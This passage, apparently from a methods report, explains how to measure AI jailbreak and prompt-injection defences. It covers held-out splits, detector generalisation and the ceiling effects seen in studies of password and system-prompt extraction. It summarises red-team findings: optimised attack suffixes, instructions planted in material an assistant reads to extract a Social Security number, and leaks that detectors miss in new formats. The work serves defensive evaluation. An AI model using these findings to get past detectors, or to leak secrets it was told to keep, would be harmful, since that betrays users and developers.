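| 2 | 32% | 42% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The overlap is even worse when measured per test prompt. With five versions of each request and a random 80/20 split, a test prompt has no other version in training only if the other four also landed in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A filter that only memorised the requests in its training data could therefore catch about 99.8% of the test attacks, but it would catch none that used a new request.

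Whole requests should be assigned to one side of the split before anything else is divided. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions, puts every paraphrase and disguised version of a source example in the same partition. *Gate AI* (2026) evaluates one detector twice on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. The first evaluation splits the samples individually, while the second keeps together all samples with the same parent prompt, along with near-duplicates that share roughly 80% or more of their text fragments. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the detector gains from having seen related samples. *Gate AI* uses the individual split for its headline result, but the grouped split is the better guide to performance on new requests.

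Angell and colleagues checked their forecast with a random 30/70 split of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they describe no grouping by request. Without grouping, the chance that a particular request had no rewording in the 30% used for fitting was about 0.7²⁵, or one in 7,500. The result therefore supports a claim about new wordings of familiar requests, although they describe it as a prediction for unseen queries.

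An extreme case shows why the difference matters. Suppose that three of the 309 requests fail often in every wording and the rest never fail. A random split would almost certainly put all three on both sides, and the forecast would correctly predict a dangerous prompt in deployment. If the tester instead placed 93 whole requests in the fit set and 216 in the deployment set, the fit set would miss all three with probability

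(216 × 215 × 214) / (309 × 308 × 307) = 34%.

In a third of such splits, the forecast risk would be zero even though the deployment set would contain all three dangerous requests. Repeating the grouped split many times would reveal this weakness without any new answers from the model.

### The password game

Schwarzer and Niekum held out both secrets and prompts when they tested their method of fine-tuning a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In their main language-model experiment, a password game, the model's instructions contain a secret one-token password and an order never to reveal it. Each user prompt tries to extract the password. The leak probability p(x) is the probability that the first token of the reply is the password, which the researchers could calculate exactly without sampling.

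The researchers used 40 passwords and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters. In each run they randomly chose 33 passwords for training and held out the other seven. Every password had 1,870 prompts from five families. Four moderately difficult families supplied 466 prompts each, and a fifth supplied six prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. The researchers halved each family, so each half of the full set contained 935 prompts, including three with suffixes. They trained on one half with the 33 training passwords and tested on the other with the seven held-out ones.

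For each held-out password, they forecast the worst of 891 deployment prompts from a fit set of 44. The three suffix prompts make up 0.32% of the 935, so the fit set usually contains none of them. Drawing 44 prompts for the fit set is the same as leaving 891 out, and the first suffix prompt is among those left out with probability 891/935. Given that, the second is left out with probability 890/934, and the third with probability 889/933. The fit set therefore misses all three with probability

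(891 × 890 × 889) / (935 × 934 × 933) = 86.5%, or about 87%.

The deployment set contains at least one of the three prompts unless all three fall among the 44 fit prompts, which happens about once in 10,000 splits. The researchers chose these numbers to recreate a deployment with a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the small test missed.

Training reduced the mean squared error in forecasts of the base-10 logarithm of the leak probability from 3.08 to 0.070, so the typical error fell from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. Schwarzer and Niekum report an average improvement of about 60-fold over ten runs, but a few runs with large improvements raise that average. The median improvement was 46-fold, and dividing the mean error before training by the mean error after training gives 44-fold.

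They compared this with two simpler approaches. Direct risk minimisation trains the model to leak less without considering the forecast. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects its forecasts with a straight-line adjustment learned from the 33 training passwords. Separately or together, the two approaches reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. An earlier version of the paper gave direct risk minimisation a factor of about 16, because the researchers had mistakenly used a different rule for estimating how rare each score was. A comparison of defences should use the same measurement procedure for all of them.

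Direct risk minimisation made the model safer on these prompts, lowering the highest leak probability for held-out passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude, as forecast training also did. However, low leak probabilities do not guarantee accurate forecasts, and forecasts were less accurate after direct risk minimisation than after forecast training.

The split supports a claim about new passwords and new prompts from known families. Because the password and the prompts change together, the result doesn't show which of the two is harder to generalise to. Testers could find out by also running the test prompts on the training passwords and the training prompts on the held-out passwords. The result doesn't cover new families, since training included all five. It also doesn't cover new attackers, because the researchers optimised the suffixes against the original model and did not repeat this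 after training. An attacker with access to the trained model might find suffixes that work better.

### When the fit set comes from the mildest family

In another experiment on the same prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately made the fit set unrepresentative. They drew all 44 fit prompts from the mildest of the five families and the 891 deployment prompts from the other four, with 296, 296 and 295 from the three moderately difficult families and four from the suffix family. On the original model, the leak probability stayed below 0.7% for all prompts from the mildest family, while it exceeded 50% for suffix prompts on 25 of the 40 passwords.

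| Mean squared forecast error | Ordinary random split | Fit set from the mildest family |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.08 | 13.83 |
| Original model, calibrated forecast | 0.739 | 1.184 |
| After forecast training | 0.070 | 0.455 |

An error of 13.83 means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 5,000. The forecast for the original model was too low in 67 of 70 cases (seven held-out passwords in each of ten runs). A developer who tested only mild prompts and trusted the line would have been badly misled.

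Training cut the error about 59-fold on average, close to the result for the ordinary split. However, the researchers had arranged the training data in the same way, with fit sets from the mildest family and deployment sets from the other four, so the model had trained on samples of every family in the test deployment. They state that this does not test an unforeseen shift. Such a test would, for example, leave all suffix prompts out of training and introduce them only in the final deployment set.

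A straight-line correction to the forecasts cut the error from 13.83 to 1.184 without changing the model. This suggests that much of the forecast error is predictable and easy to remove when a developer knows how deployment will differ from the test and has examples of both. Developers can't fit this correction for a shift they didn't foresee, because they have no examples of it.

The two improvement factors may also be similar partly by coincidence. For the shifted runs, the researchers chose the saved version of each model with the lowest forecast error on the training data, whereas for the ordinary runs they used the final version. Two of the shifted runs became unstable before training ended, though both had already produced a usable version.

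### What happens when a whole family or dataset is new

Studies of detectors provide more direct evidence about unfamiliar attacks. A detector scores each prompt, and the operator blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Studies often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (such as an attack) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (such as a harmless prompt). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

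Luo and colleagues trained a predictor to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones using a model's internal signals. Its AUROC was 0.930 when all versions of a request were kept on the same side of the train-test split. It fell to 0.875 when the test family was also absent from training, and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks. The first drop is uncertain because the experiment had only 100 attacks, 27 of them successful, and the 95% interval for 0.875 runs from 0.800 to 0.939. The second drop is much clearer, since the interval for 0.725 runs from 0.680 to 0.788.

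Part of a predictor's success on known families may come from learning which families tend to work. In the same study, the best simple baseline used each family's success rate and reached an AUROC of about 0.77. That rate isn't available for an untested family.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) held out whole datasets. It combined 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 samples in total, and trained detectors on the internal signals of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation divides the samples at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests on each dataset in turn, after training on all the others.

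| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of scoring a harmless prompt above an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. On mosscap, a set of attempts to extract passwords, the detector's accuracy was 99.5% when it had trained on other samples from mosscap and 79.4% when it had not. Since mosscap contains only attacks, the share of missed attacks rose from one in 200 to about one in five. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different samples of the dataset. Fomin had also merged a small related dataset into mosscap because both used the same password instructions, and leaving the smaller dataset in training would have undermined the test.

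Datasets differ recognisably in format and style, and a classifier could identify a sample's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so identifying the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. This explains only part of the accuracy gap, because a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained on five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts. None of seven standard techniques for improving generalisation came close to removing the gap.

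AUROC may fall partly because the calculation combines scores from many separately trained detectors, whose scales can differ. An operator has a similar problem, though, because they must set the threshold before the new attacks arrive.

An average over held-out datasets can hide a very poor result on one of them, just as a mean failure rate can. The Llama detector's average accuracy was 81.8%, but it caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Fomin notes that if the datasets were built in similar ways, holding one out will understate how much performance drops in deployment.

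These experiments retrain a detector for each split, but most buyers choose among finished products. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 released detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads. The table shows the share of injections that five of these detectors caught on three benchmarks, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs.

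| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in it. A buyer who compared detectors only on BIPIA would have picked the one that caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical order.

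The audit also suggests that holding out attack texts may not be enough. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside the longer records that an agent's tools return, it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so familiar wording gave it no advantage in the new format. Horizon-Labs, whose developers had trained it on agent-style inputs, did best on both agent benchmarks without sharing data with either. This is consistent with the input format affecting detection, although the detectors differ in other ways too.

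Overlap is hard to rule out for a finished product. Only two of the 15 detectors had enough public training data to audit, and a search for exact copies misses rewordings. Dates can provide stronger evidence. Liu also tested a general-purpose Llama model as a judge. Its training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model can't have seen that benchmark. It caught 55.3% of the injections there.

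### Reusing a test set

A held-out set loses its value as the developer learns from it. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 held-out prompts, and the developer adds those 50 to a blocklist. The measured failure rate drops from 5% to zero, while the rate on new prompts stays at about 5%. More often, developers read the failures and adjust the defence, which has a similar but milder effect. So does trying many versions and keeping the one with the best held-out score, because the best score is usually partly luck (the winner's curse).

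Samples used to choose a threshold are also no longer held out. *Gate AI* applies one threshold to all 16 benchmarks instead of tuning one for each, but it chooses that threshold on the same held-out samples it uses to report results. Liu sets each detector's threshold on the harmless inputs used in the evaluation and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The bias is probably small when only one number is chosen using hundreds or thousands of samples, but it grows with the number of choices.

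Training against a single split may carry a similar risk. Schwarzer and Niekum first split each password's prompts into fit and deployment sets and kept that split fixed throughout training. With this fixed split, the squared forecast error for held-out passwords rose from 2.9 to 6.36. The later procedure, which redrew the split at every step, produced the large improvement described above. It also trained for longer and rescored the prompts more often, so the fixed split may explain only part of the difference.

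The usual protection is to keep two held-out sets. The developer can consult the first, a development set, as often as necessary. The developer does not look at the second, a confirmation set, until the defence, the judge and the threshold are final, and then uses it once. If the result is disappointing and the developer resumes development, that set becomes another development set and the next claim requires a new confirmation set.

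A new test set is easy to draw when a program generates the cases. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied ways for small firms to disguise confidential prices and costs before sending prompts to a cloud provider. With one disguise, the provider could recover a firm's profit margin to within five percentage points in 25.0% of cases from a single prompt, and in 59.4% after 16 prompts about the same numbers. The main test used 60 invented firms. The researchers then generated new firms, and recovery again increased with more prompts, as it did on the full test set of 250 firms.

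That confirmation makes it unlikely that the first 60 firms were a lucky sample. It can't show whether the invented firms resemble real ones, because the new firms came from the same generator. Li and colleagues examined part of that question separately by changing the population of firms and the attacker's prior knowledge. Jailbreak tests have the same limitation. New rewordings of old requests can confirm that a result holds across wordings, but testing whether it holds for new families requires prompts from families that weren't used before.

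*PIDS-Bench* comes with a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so readers can detect later changes to the split. Freezing a benchmark this way makes results comparable, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning to the test or training on it. A tester could publish one frozen set for comparisons and draw a fresh, private set by the same written procedure to confirm the results.

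### Holding out the measurement

Training can also overfit to a tester's measure of success. Schwarzer and Niekum trained their models to reduce one kind of forecast error for one score, so a lower error might not reflect any broader change. Their main procedure blocks the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's leak score. When they removed this restriction in an early experiment, the squared forecast error for held-out passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. A tester who measured only the forecast error would have missed that the model had become less safe.

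The trained models were later checked with five forecasting methods not used in training. Two fitted the line to a different number of top scores, two estimated the rarity of each score differently, and one fitted a different type of curve. In a version of the game that gave the model stricter instructions, the squared error under these methods fell by factors of 153 to 632 for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The improvement was therefore not specific to the exact line used in training. However, all five methods still extrapolate from the highest scores and use the same leak score.

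That score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by writing a few harmless words and then giving the password. Schwarzer and Niekum tested for this with the 4-billion-parameter model, again with the stricter instructions. For each of seven held-out passwords in each of three runs, they took the 32 prompts that had been riskiest for the original model and 64 random ones. They sampled four answers to each prompt, up to 64 tokens long, and searched the full text for the password. This gave 3 × 7 × 96 × 4 = 8,064 answers per training method.

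| Model | Password in the first token | Password only later | All leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 218 | 170 | 388 (4.8%) |
| After direct risk minimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After forecast training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the original model, 44% of the leaks came only after the first token, so counting only first-token leaks would have missed them. The search found these late leaks, which makes the zeros for the trained models more informative.

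The zero leak counts are limited evidence, too. The rule of three would put the leak rate for this mix of prompts below 0.04% if all 8,064 answers were independent, but they involve at most 21 different passwords. If a trained model reliably leaked a few passwords and protected the rest, finding no leaks among 21 randomly chosen passwords would only show that fewer than about 13% were exposed. The 32 riskiest prompts were the riskiest for the original model, and others may be more dangerous after training. A search for the exact password would also miss an answer that spelled it out letter by letter or translated it.

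The choice of measurement also affected how large the side effects of training appeared. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured how much training had changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. At the first generated token, direct risk minimisation had changed them 149 times as much as forecast training, but that token almost always just opens the model's private reasoning. With the reasoning switched off, the ratio at the first token of the reply was only 1.8. The researchers then read each trained model's complete replies to 16 ordinary prompts. The models with forecast training answered 14 to 16 normally, compared with 15 for the original model. The models trained with direct risk minimisation answered between none and nine normally, and they most often stopped after their reasoning without replying.

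## When the baseline already leaks often

Some models fail so often before any defence is added that several measures reach their ceiling, meaning they can rise no further and can't tell these models apart. In *Just Ask* (2026), an automated attacker obtained the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from all 41 models it tried. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and others that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models and got every model to commit every type of violation targeted.

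### What each measure shows at the ceiling

Suppose we test a model with 1,000 prompts designed to extract a password. Before a defence, 400 of them always succeed, 400 succeed half the time and 200 never succeed. After the defence, 40 always succeed, 100 succeed 10% of the time and 860 never succeed.

| Summary of p(x) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 5% |
| Maximum | 100% | 100% |
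| 99th percentile | 100% | 100% |
| 95th percentile | 100% | 10% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 100% | 82% |
| Median | 50% | 0% |
| Share of prompts above 50% | 40% | 4% |

A quantile stays at 100% as long as the share of prompts that always leak is larger than its tail fraction. The 99th percentile therefore can't fall until the defence has fixed 390 of the 400 worst prompts, and the average of the worst 1% can't fall until it has fixed 391. The maximum, both percentiles and both tail averages would also have been the same before the defence if all 1,000 prompts had always leaked.

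The unchanged maximum is correct, because an attacker who knows one of the 40 remaining prompts still gets the password every time. The mean reflects the improvement against an attacker who has to pick prompts at random, who now needs 20 attempts on average instead of 1.7.

The competition results show the same contrast. The share of target behaviours that someone elicited at least once was 100% for every model, but the share of user sessions that ended in a violation still differed between models. How close a model came to 100% also depended on the number of attempts. On a selected subset of the attacks, models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query, and most reached nearly 100% with ten.

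A success rate based on volunteers' sessions depends on who attacked which model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a later competition, found that the models with higher success rates had not systematically attracted more users. But the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mostly reflect the skills of a few people.

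A lenient judge can make success rates look close to 100% when they aren't. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna-7B, an old model, five attacks had success rates between 92% and 100% under the judge that only searched for refusal phrases. Under the judge with written scoring instructions, the same five ranged from 6% to 100%. The researchers also sent plain requests to Llama 2, another old model, 100 times each. The phrase search counted at least one answer as a success for 100% of requests, and the stricter judge did so for 50%.

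### Differences, ratios and odds

Cutting a leaky model's failure probability from 0.90 to 0.09 and cutting a safer model's from 0.010 to 0.001 are both tenfold reductions, but other comparisons make them look very different. The absolute reductions, for example, are 0.81 and 0.009.

| Comparison | Leaky model | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0.90 → 0.09 | 0.010 → 0.001 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 |
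| Absolute drop | 81 points | 0.9 points |
| Failures prevented per 1,000 answers | 810 | 9 |
| Fall in log-odds | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Average attempts to first failure | 1.1 → 11 | 100 → 1,000 |

The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The odds fall by a factor of 91 on the leaky model, because failures become 10 times rarer and safe answers become 9.1 times as common. On the safer model, nearly all answers were already safe, so the odds fall by a factor of only 10.1.

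Which defence achieves more depends on the threat. In ordinary traffic, the defence on the leaky model prevents 90 times as many failures. Against an attacker who keeps retrying one prompt, the defence on the safer model adds 900 attempts on average, while the defence on the leaky model adds only 10. No single comparison shows both facts, so a tester should always publish the two probabilities.

Log-odds can also exaggerate changes in probabilities near 1. An attacker would barely notice a fall from 0.999 to 0.990, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.010 to 0.001.

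The higher a model's baseline failure rate, the less that rate can rise under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measure how much a model's failure rate rises when an attack rewrites a harmful request, a difference they call the Resilience Gap. Across eight open models and eleven attacks, the rate rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model that already fails on 95% of plain requests can't have a gap above five points, so by this measure it would look more resilient than the average model in the test. The researchers accordingly treat safety on plain requests and resistance to attack as separate properties.

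The average gap also combines two very different groups of models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged about zero. Three of those five failed less often under attack than on plain requests. They may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the judge may have made errors.

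The benchmark grades each model by dividing its failure rate by a reference model's, and a ratio of 3 or more earns the lowest grade. If the reference model failed more than one-third of the time, no model could earn the lowest grade, because that would require a failure rate above 100%.

### The elicitation score near certainty

Forecasts of the worst prompt use the elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper limit. When p is close to 1, −log p is close to 1 − p, so ψ is roughly −log(1 − p). Each extra nine in p, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, therefore adds about 2.3 to the score.

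| p | ψ |
|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 |

On the transformed scale used for the forecast, the step from 0.99 to 0.9999 is as large as the step from 0.37 to 0.99, although the first step makes almost no difference to an attacker. A few prompts with probabilities very close to 1 can therefore determine the slope of a forecast line.

Sampling can't measure these scores well. If all 100 answers to a prompt are leaks, the estimated p is 1 and ψ is infinite. Judge errors limit the measurable score further. If the judge misses 5% of leaks, the recorded rate for a prompt that always leaks settles at 95%, which gives a ψ of about 3.0.

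Schwarzer and Niekum fit the line in ψ but measure the forecast's error in log p, so the same misfit produces a much smaller error when p is near 1. If the line is off by 0.1 in ψ at p = 0.99, the forecast probability changes by about 0.1%. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the same misfit changes it about tenfold. A leak-prone model can therefore have a small forecast error even if the line fits its scores badly.

A model's scores may stop rising even when the score has no upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on several scores for real chatbot conversations, including an automated toxicity rating converted to ψ. With 5,000 fit conversations and 50,000 deployment conversations, the forecasts of the highest toxicity score were too high on average by about three times the amount expected from ranking noise alone. They suggest that the scores level off in a part of the tail that the fit set doesn't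 reach. A check with other fit-set sizes was too noisy to confirm this.

### The first Qwen3-8B experiment

In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, a model has to keep a password secret when given hostile prompts. They measured the benefit of their training by an improvement factor, the squared forecast error before training divided by the squared error after it. The factor was about 60 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the ceiling limited it to 1.44 for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion.

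For the larger model, the researchers made a new set of prompts of the same five kinds, with suffixes optimised against Qwen3-8B. Each of the three runs used seven held-out passwords and 891 deployment prompts per password, or 6,237 prompts per run. Before training, between 170 and 263 of these prompts had a leak probability above 0.1. The worst prompt's leak probability was at least 0.99 in 16 of the 21 combinations of run and password.

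The experiment was supposed to test whether a small fit set can predict a danger it does not contain. But the 170 to 263 prompts near the ceiling made up 2.7% to 4.2% of the total. If they were spread evenly over the passwords, a fit set of 44 would include at least one 70% to 85% of the time. When a fit set did include such prompts, the forecast and the true worst case were often both close to 1. The baseline's mean squared error was only 1.18, compared with 3.08 for the smaller model.

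That accounts for only part of the low improvement factor. The baseline error was only 2.6 times smaller than the smaller model's, but the mean squared error after training was 0.91, 13 times the smaller model's 0.070. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the small baseline error to the prompts and the large error after training to too little training. They tested the second explanation by changing the training while keeping the same kind of prompts.

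| Training steps | Learning rate | Passwords per update | Factor in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00001 | 33 | 1.19, 1.93, 1.21 | 1.44 |
| 600 | 0.00001 | 33 | 3.6, 9.6, 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 33 | 7.8, 18.1, 22.4 | 16.1 |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 8 | 14.2, 64.7, 23.1 | 34.0 |

With the settings in the last row, the error after training fell to 0.049, below the smaller model's 0.070. So the larger model was not inherently harder to train, and the first result would have been a poor guide to how the method works on bigger models. The researchers did not measure side effects on ordinary prompts in any of these runs, so the faster training may have changed the model more in other ways.

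In the first experiment, training lowered the highest held-out leak probability by about 53 orders of magnitude but improved the forecasts by a factor of only 1.44. A reader who saw only the forecasts might conclude that training had done almost nothing.

### Making leaks rare again

To study rare failures at every model size, Schwarzer and Niekum made the game harder for the attacker. They call the resulting sets of prompts hardened banks and built them in three steps:

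1. They gave the model a stricter instruction. It describes users as untrusted, forbids indirect disclosure, prescribes a fixed refusal and includes three examples of refusing.
2. They optimised new suffixes against this instruction, aiming for six successful prompts per password. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the first round broke no password, and they kept those unsuccessful prompts.
3. They removed one family at every size, harmless requests with the password inserted in them, because it could stay near the ceiling even under the stricter instruction.

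The table gives the improvement factors on the hardened banks. Its last column gives the squared error of a forecast that ignores the test and always predicts a worst leak probability of 1 for the untrained model.

| Parameters | Factor in each run | Average factor | Error of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49 to 1,801 (ten runs) | 510 | 0.017 |
| 1.7 billion | 186, 1,335, 73 | 532 | 195.6 |
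| 4 billion | 438, 3,820, 240 | 1,499 | 0.009 |
| 8 billion | 6.0, 162, 224 | 131 | 0.639 |

The improvement factor for the largest model rose from 1.44 to 131, but its error after training was 0.97, slightly higher than the 0.91 in the first experiment. Almost the whole rise came from a worse baseline. On the hardened banks, the untrained models' forecasts were off by about four to six orders of magnitude on average, which left much more room for improvement. An improvement factor is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the errors before and after training.

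In the 8-billion-parameter run with a factor of 6.0, a single held-out password accounted for 92% of the error after training. The untrained model's forecast for that password was almost exact, while the trained model's was too high by four orders of magnitude.

### A forecast that is always 1

"Always 1" was typically off by a factor of less than 1.4 for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models and about 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. It did well because, although hardening made leaks rare across prompts, nearly every password still had at least one prompt that almost always worked. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the optimised suffixes had failed, "Always 1" was typically off by 14 orders of magnitude.

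The constant forecast is accurate at three sizes but has little use. It gives the same answer for every password, so it can't identify the most exposed one, and it would be badly wrong about a model that a defence had made safe. An ordinary correction can also turn into a constant unintentionally. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted a straight-line adjustment to the untrained models' forecasts, the result was often almost the same for every password. They therefore checked the adjustment's slope as well as its error, because a slope near zero means that the original forecast barely affects the corrected one.

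A tester can guard against this by including the best constant forecast in the comparison. If a method does no better, the test has not shown that the method can distinguish high risks from low ones. Measurements of current risk need a similar comparison, because a detector that labels every attack successful is 95% accurate on a test where 95% of attacks succeed.

### Averaging ratios

The factor of 510 for the smallest model on its hardened bank is an average of ten ratios, one per run. Dividing the total error before training by the total error after it gives 171 for the same runs. Both figures are correct, but they weight the runs differently.

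Suppose a defence is tested twice. The error falls from 4 to 2 in one run and from 4 to 0.004 in the other. The average of the two ratios is 501, which depends mostly on the run that went best. The pooled ratio is 8/2.004, or about 4, because it depends mostly on the run with the largest remaining error.

The average can even suggest an improvement where the total error grew. In an experiment on real users' prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3-8B simply to lower its risk, and the three runs had improvement factors of 0.25, 138 and 0.35. The forecast got worse in two of the three, but the average factor is 46. The pooled factor is 0.45, which means that the total error more than doubled. (The researchers later found that training had broken these models, which began nearly every reply with asterisks, so the numbers are useful only as an example of the arithmetic.)

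The same problem affects leak rates. If a defence cuts one prompt family's rate from 90% to 80% and another's from 1% to 0.001%, the average ratio of old to new rates is about 500, even though the first family still leaks 80% of the time. Listing the rates for every family or run avoids this, and a median ratio is a reasonable summary when the list is too long.

### Whether a harder test answers the same question

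Hardening a test arguably changes what it measures, because a stricter instruction is itself a defence and removing a successful attack family takes away the attacker's best option. Results on the hardened banks therefore can't show how risky Qwen3-8B was under its original instruction.

The objection is right about claims of that kind, but Schwarzer and Niekum asked whether training makes rare failures easier to forecast. The original prompts could not test this well because failures on them were not rare. They also report the results on those prompts. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, each result is coherent for its own question, and the only problem is comparing a factor from one set of prompts with a factor from the other. Comparing model sizes on the hardened banks is also risky, because the suffixes for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were much weaker than the rest.

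Removing the family with inserted passwords is also justified because a user who types the password already knows it, so a model that repeats it discloses nothing to that user. These prompts may still show a model breaking its instruction, but they are weak evidence of a leak. Removing a family only because it succeeds would be much harder to defend if the aim were to report the model's risk.

Removing individual prompts because of their results also creates a statistical bias. Suppose many prompts have p(x) = 0.9, and a tester samples ten answers to each and drops every prompt that leaked all ten times. About 35% of the prompts are dropped by chance, and the recorded leak rate of the rest is about 85% instead of 90%. If the tester then adds a useless defence and samples new answers, the rate returns to 90%, and the defence appears to have made the model worse. As with the winner's curse,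 measuring the baseline on fresh answers avoids this.

### Measures that still distinguish models

The share of prompts above a threshold is still informative if some prompts are below it. In the worked example, the share above 50% fell from 40% to 4% while the maximum stayed at 100%. Reporting the share at several thresholds, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, also shows whether a defence stopped leaks or only made them less frequent.

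The median and lower quantiles describe prompts that the model handles fairly well, so they have more room to change. In the hardened password game, Schwarzer and Niekum's main training method lowered the highest held-out leak probability by 44.5 orders of magnitude and the median by 29.7. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, lowered the maximum by 2.6 orders of magnitude and the median by 6.2. The gentler version helped more with typical prompts than with the worst one, a difference that the maximum alone would not show.

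Even when every attack eventually succeeds, the number of attempts needed may differ between models. *Just Ask* compares how difficult models were to attack by the number of turns the attacker needed, which averaged 2.8. This average is simple to interpret only because the attacker succeeded against all 41 models. If some attacks had run out of attempts, leaving them out of the average would make resistant models look easier to attack than they are, and a curve of success rate against number of attempts would be safer. The average number of attempts also changes little once success rates are high. A prompt that works 90% of the time needs 1.1 attempts on average, and one that works 99% of the time needs 1.01.

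A stricter definition of success can separate prompts like these. If an attack succeeds only when all ten answers are failures, a prompt with p(x) = 0.9 succeeds 35% of the time and a prompt with p(x) = 1 always succeeds. Like the ten-verdict rule in *The Great Pretender*, this definition measures an attack's reliability, so it should only supplement the ordinary failure rate.

Testers can also make the secret harder to extract. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, extraction succeeded 100% of the time on six of eight models when the secret was one digit long, but success rates differed among those models for longer secrets. They also tested a personal assistant that held a nine-digit US Social Security number, with an attacker who could plant instructions in the material the assistant read. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker got the first digit right 97.1% of the time, compared with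 88.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. In the trials where that succeeded, the attacker recovered the other eight digits 76.5% of the time on Claude and 46.8% on Gemini. Multiplying the rates gives about 74% and 41% for the whole number, a gap of 33 points.

Success rates for each prompt family show which families always succeed. If one of five families always succeeds and a defence cuts the other four from 50% to 1%, the maximum stays at 100% and the family-weighted mean falls from 60% to 21%. Only the per-family rates show the developer that one kind of prompt still needs attention.

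A paired comparison tests the same prompts before and after the defence and counts how many changed in each direction. Suppose two defences each reduce the number of leaking prompts from 600 to 500 out of 1,000. One stops 100 leaks and causes none, while the other stops 300 but causes 200 prompts to leak that did not leak before. The mean leak rate is the same for both, but the paired counts show the difference. With one answer per prompt, many of these changes could be chance, since a prompt whose leak probability p(x) stays at 0.5 gives a different result half the time. Separating real changes from noise requires several answers per prompt.

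### A defended model with no observed failures

After a successful defence, the test may find no failures. The mean, maximum and every quantile of the observed rates are then zero, and the ratio of the old rate to the new one is infinite.

A defence's effect is easier to demonstrate when the baseline leaks often. If the baseline leaks in 60% of answers and the defended model leaks in none of 1,000 independent answers, the rule of three puts the new rate below 0.3%, so the defence has reduced leaks at least 200-fold on these prompts. If the baseline had leaked in only 0.1% of answers, a useless defence would also produce 1,000 clean answers 37% of the time.

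Some testers add a small amount to each count to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Zhou and Wang use (c + 0.5)/(n + 1) for c failures in n answers when they choose attacks and set up their defence. With no failures, this gives an estimated failure rate of 4.5% for 10 answers, 0.5% for 100 and 0.05% for 1,000. These differences come entirely from the size of the test. A ratio or log-odds based on these estimates therefore depends more on how many answers the tester sampled than on the defence, and an upper limit on the failure rate is clearer.

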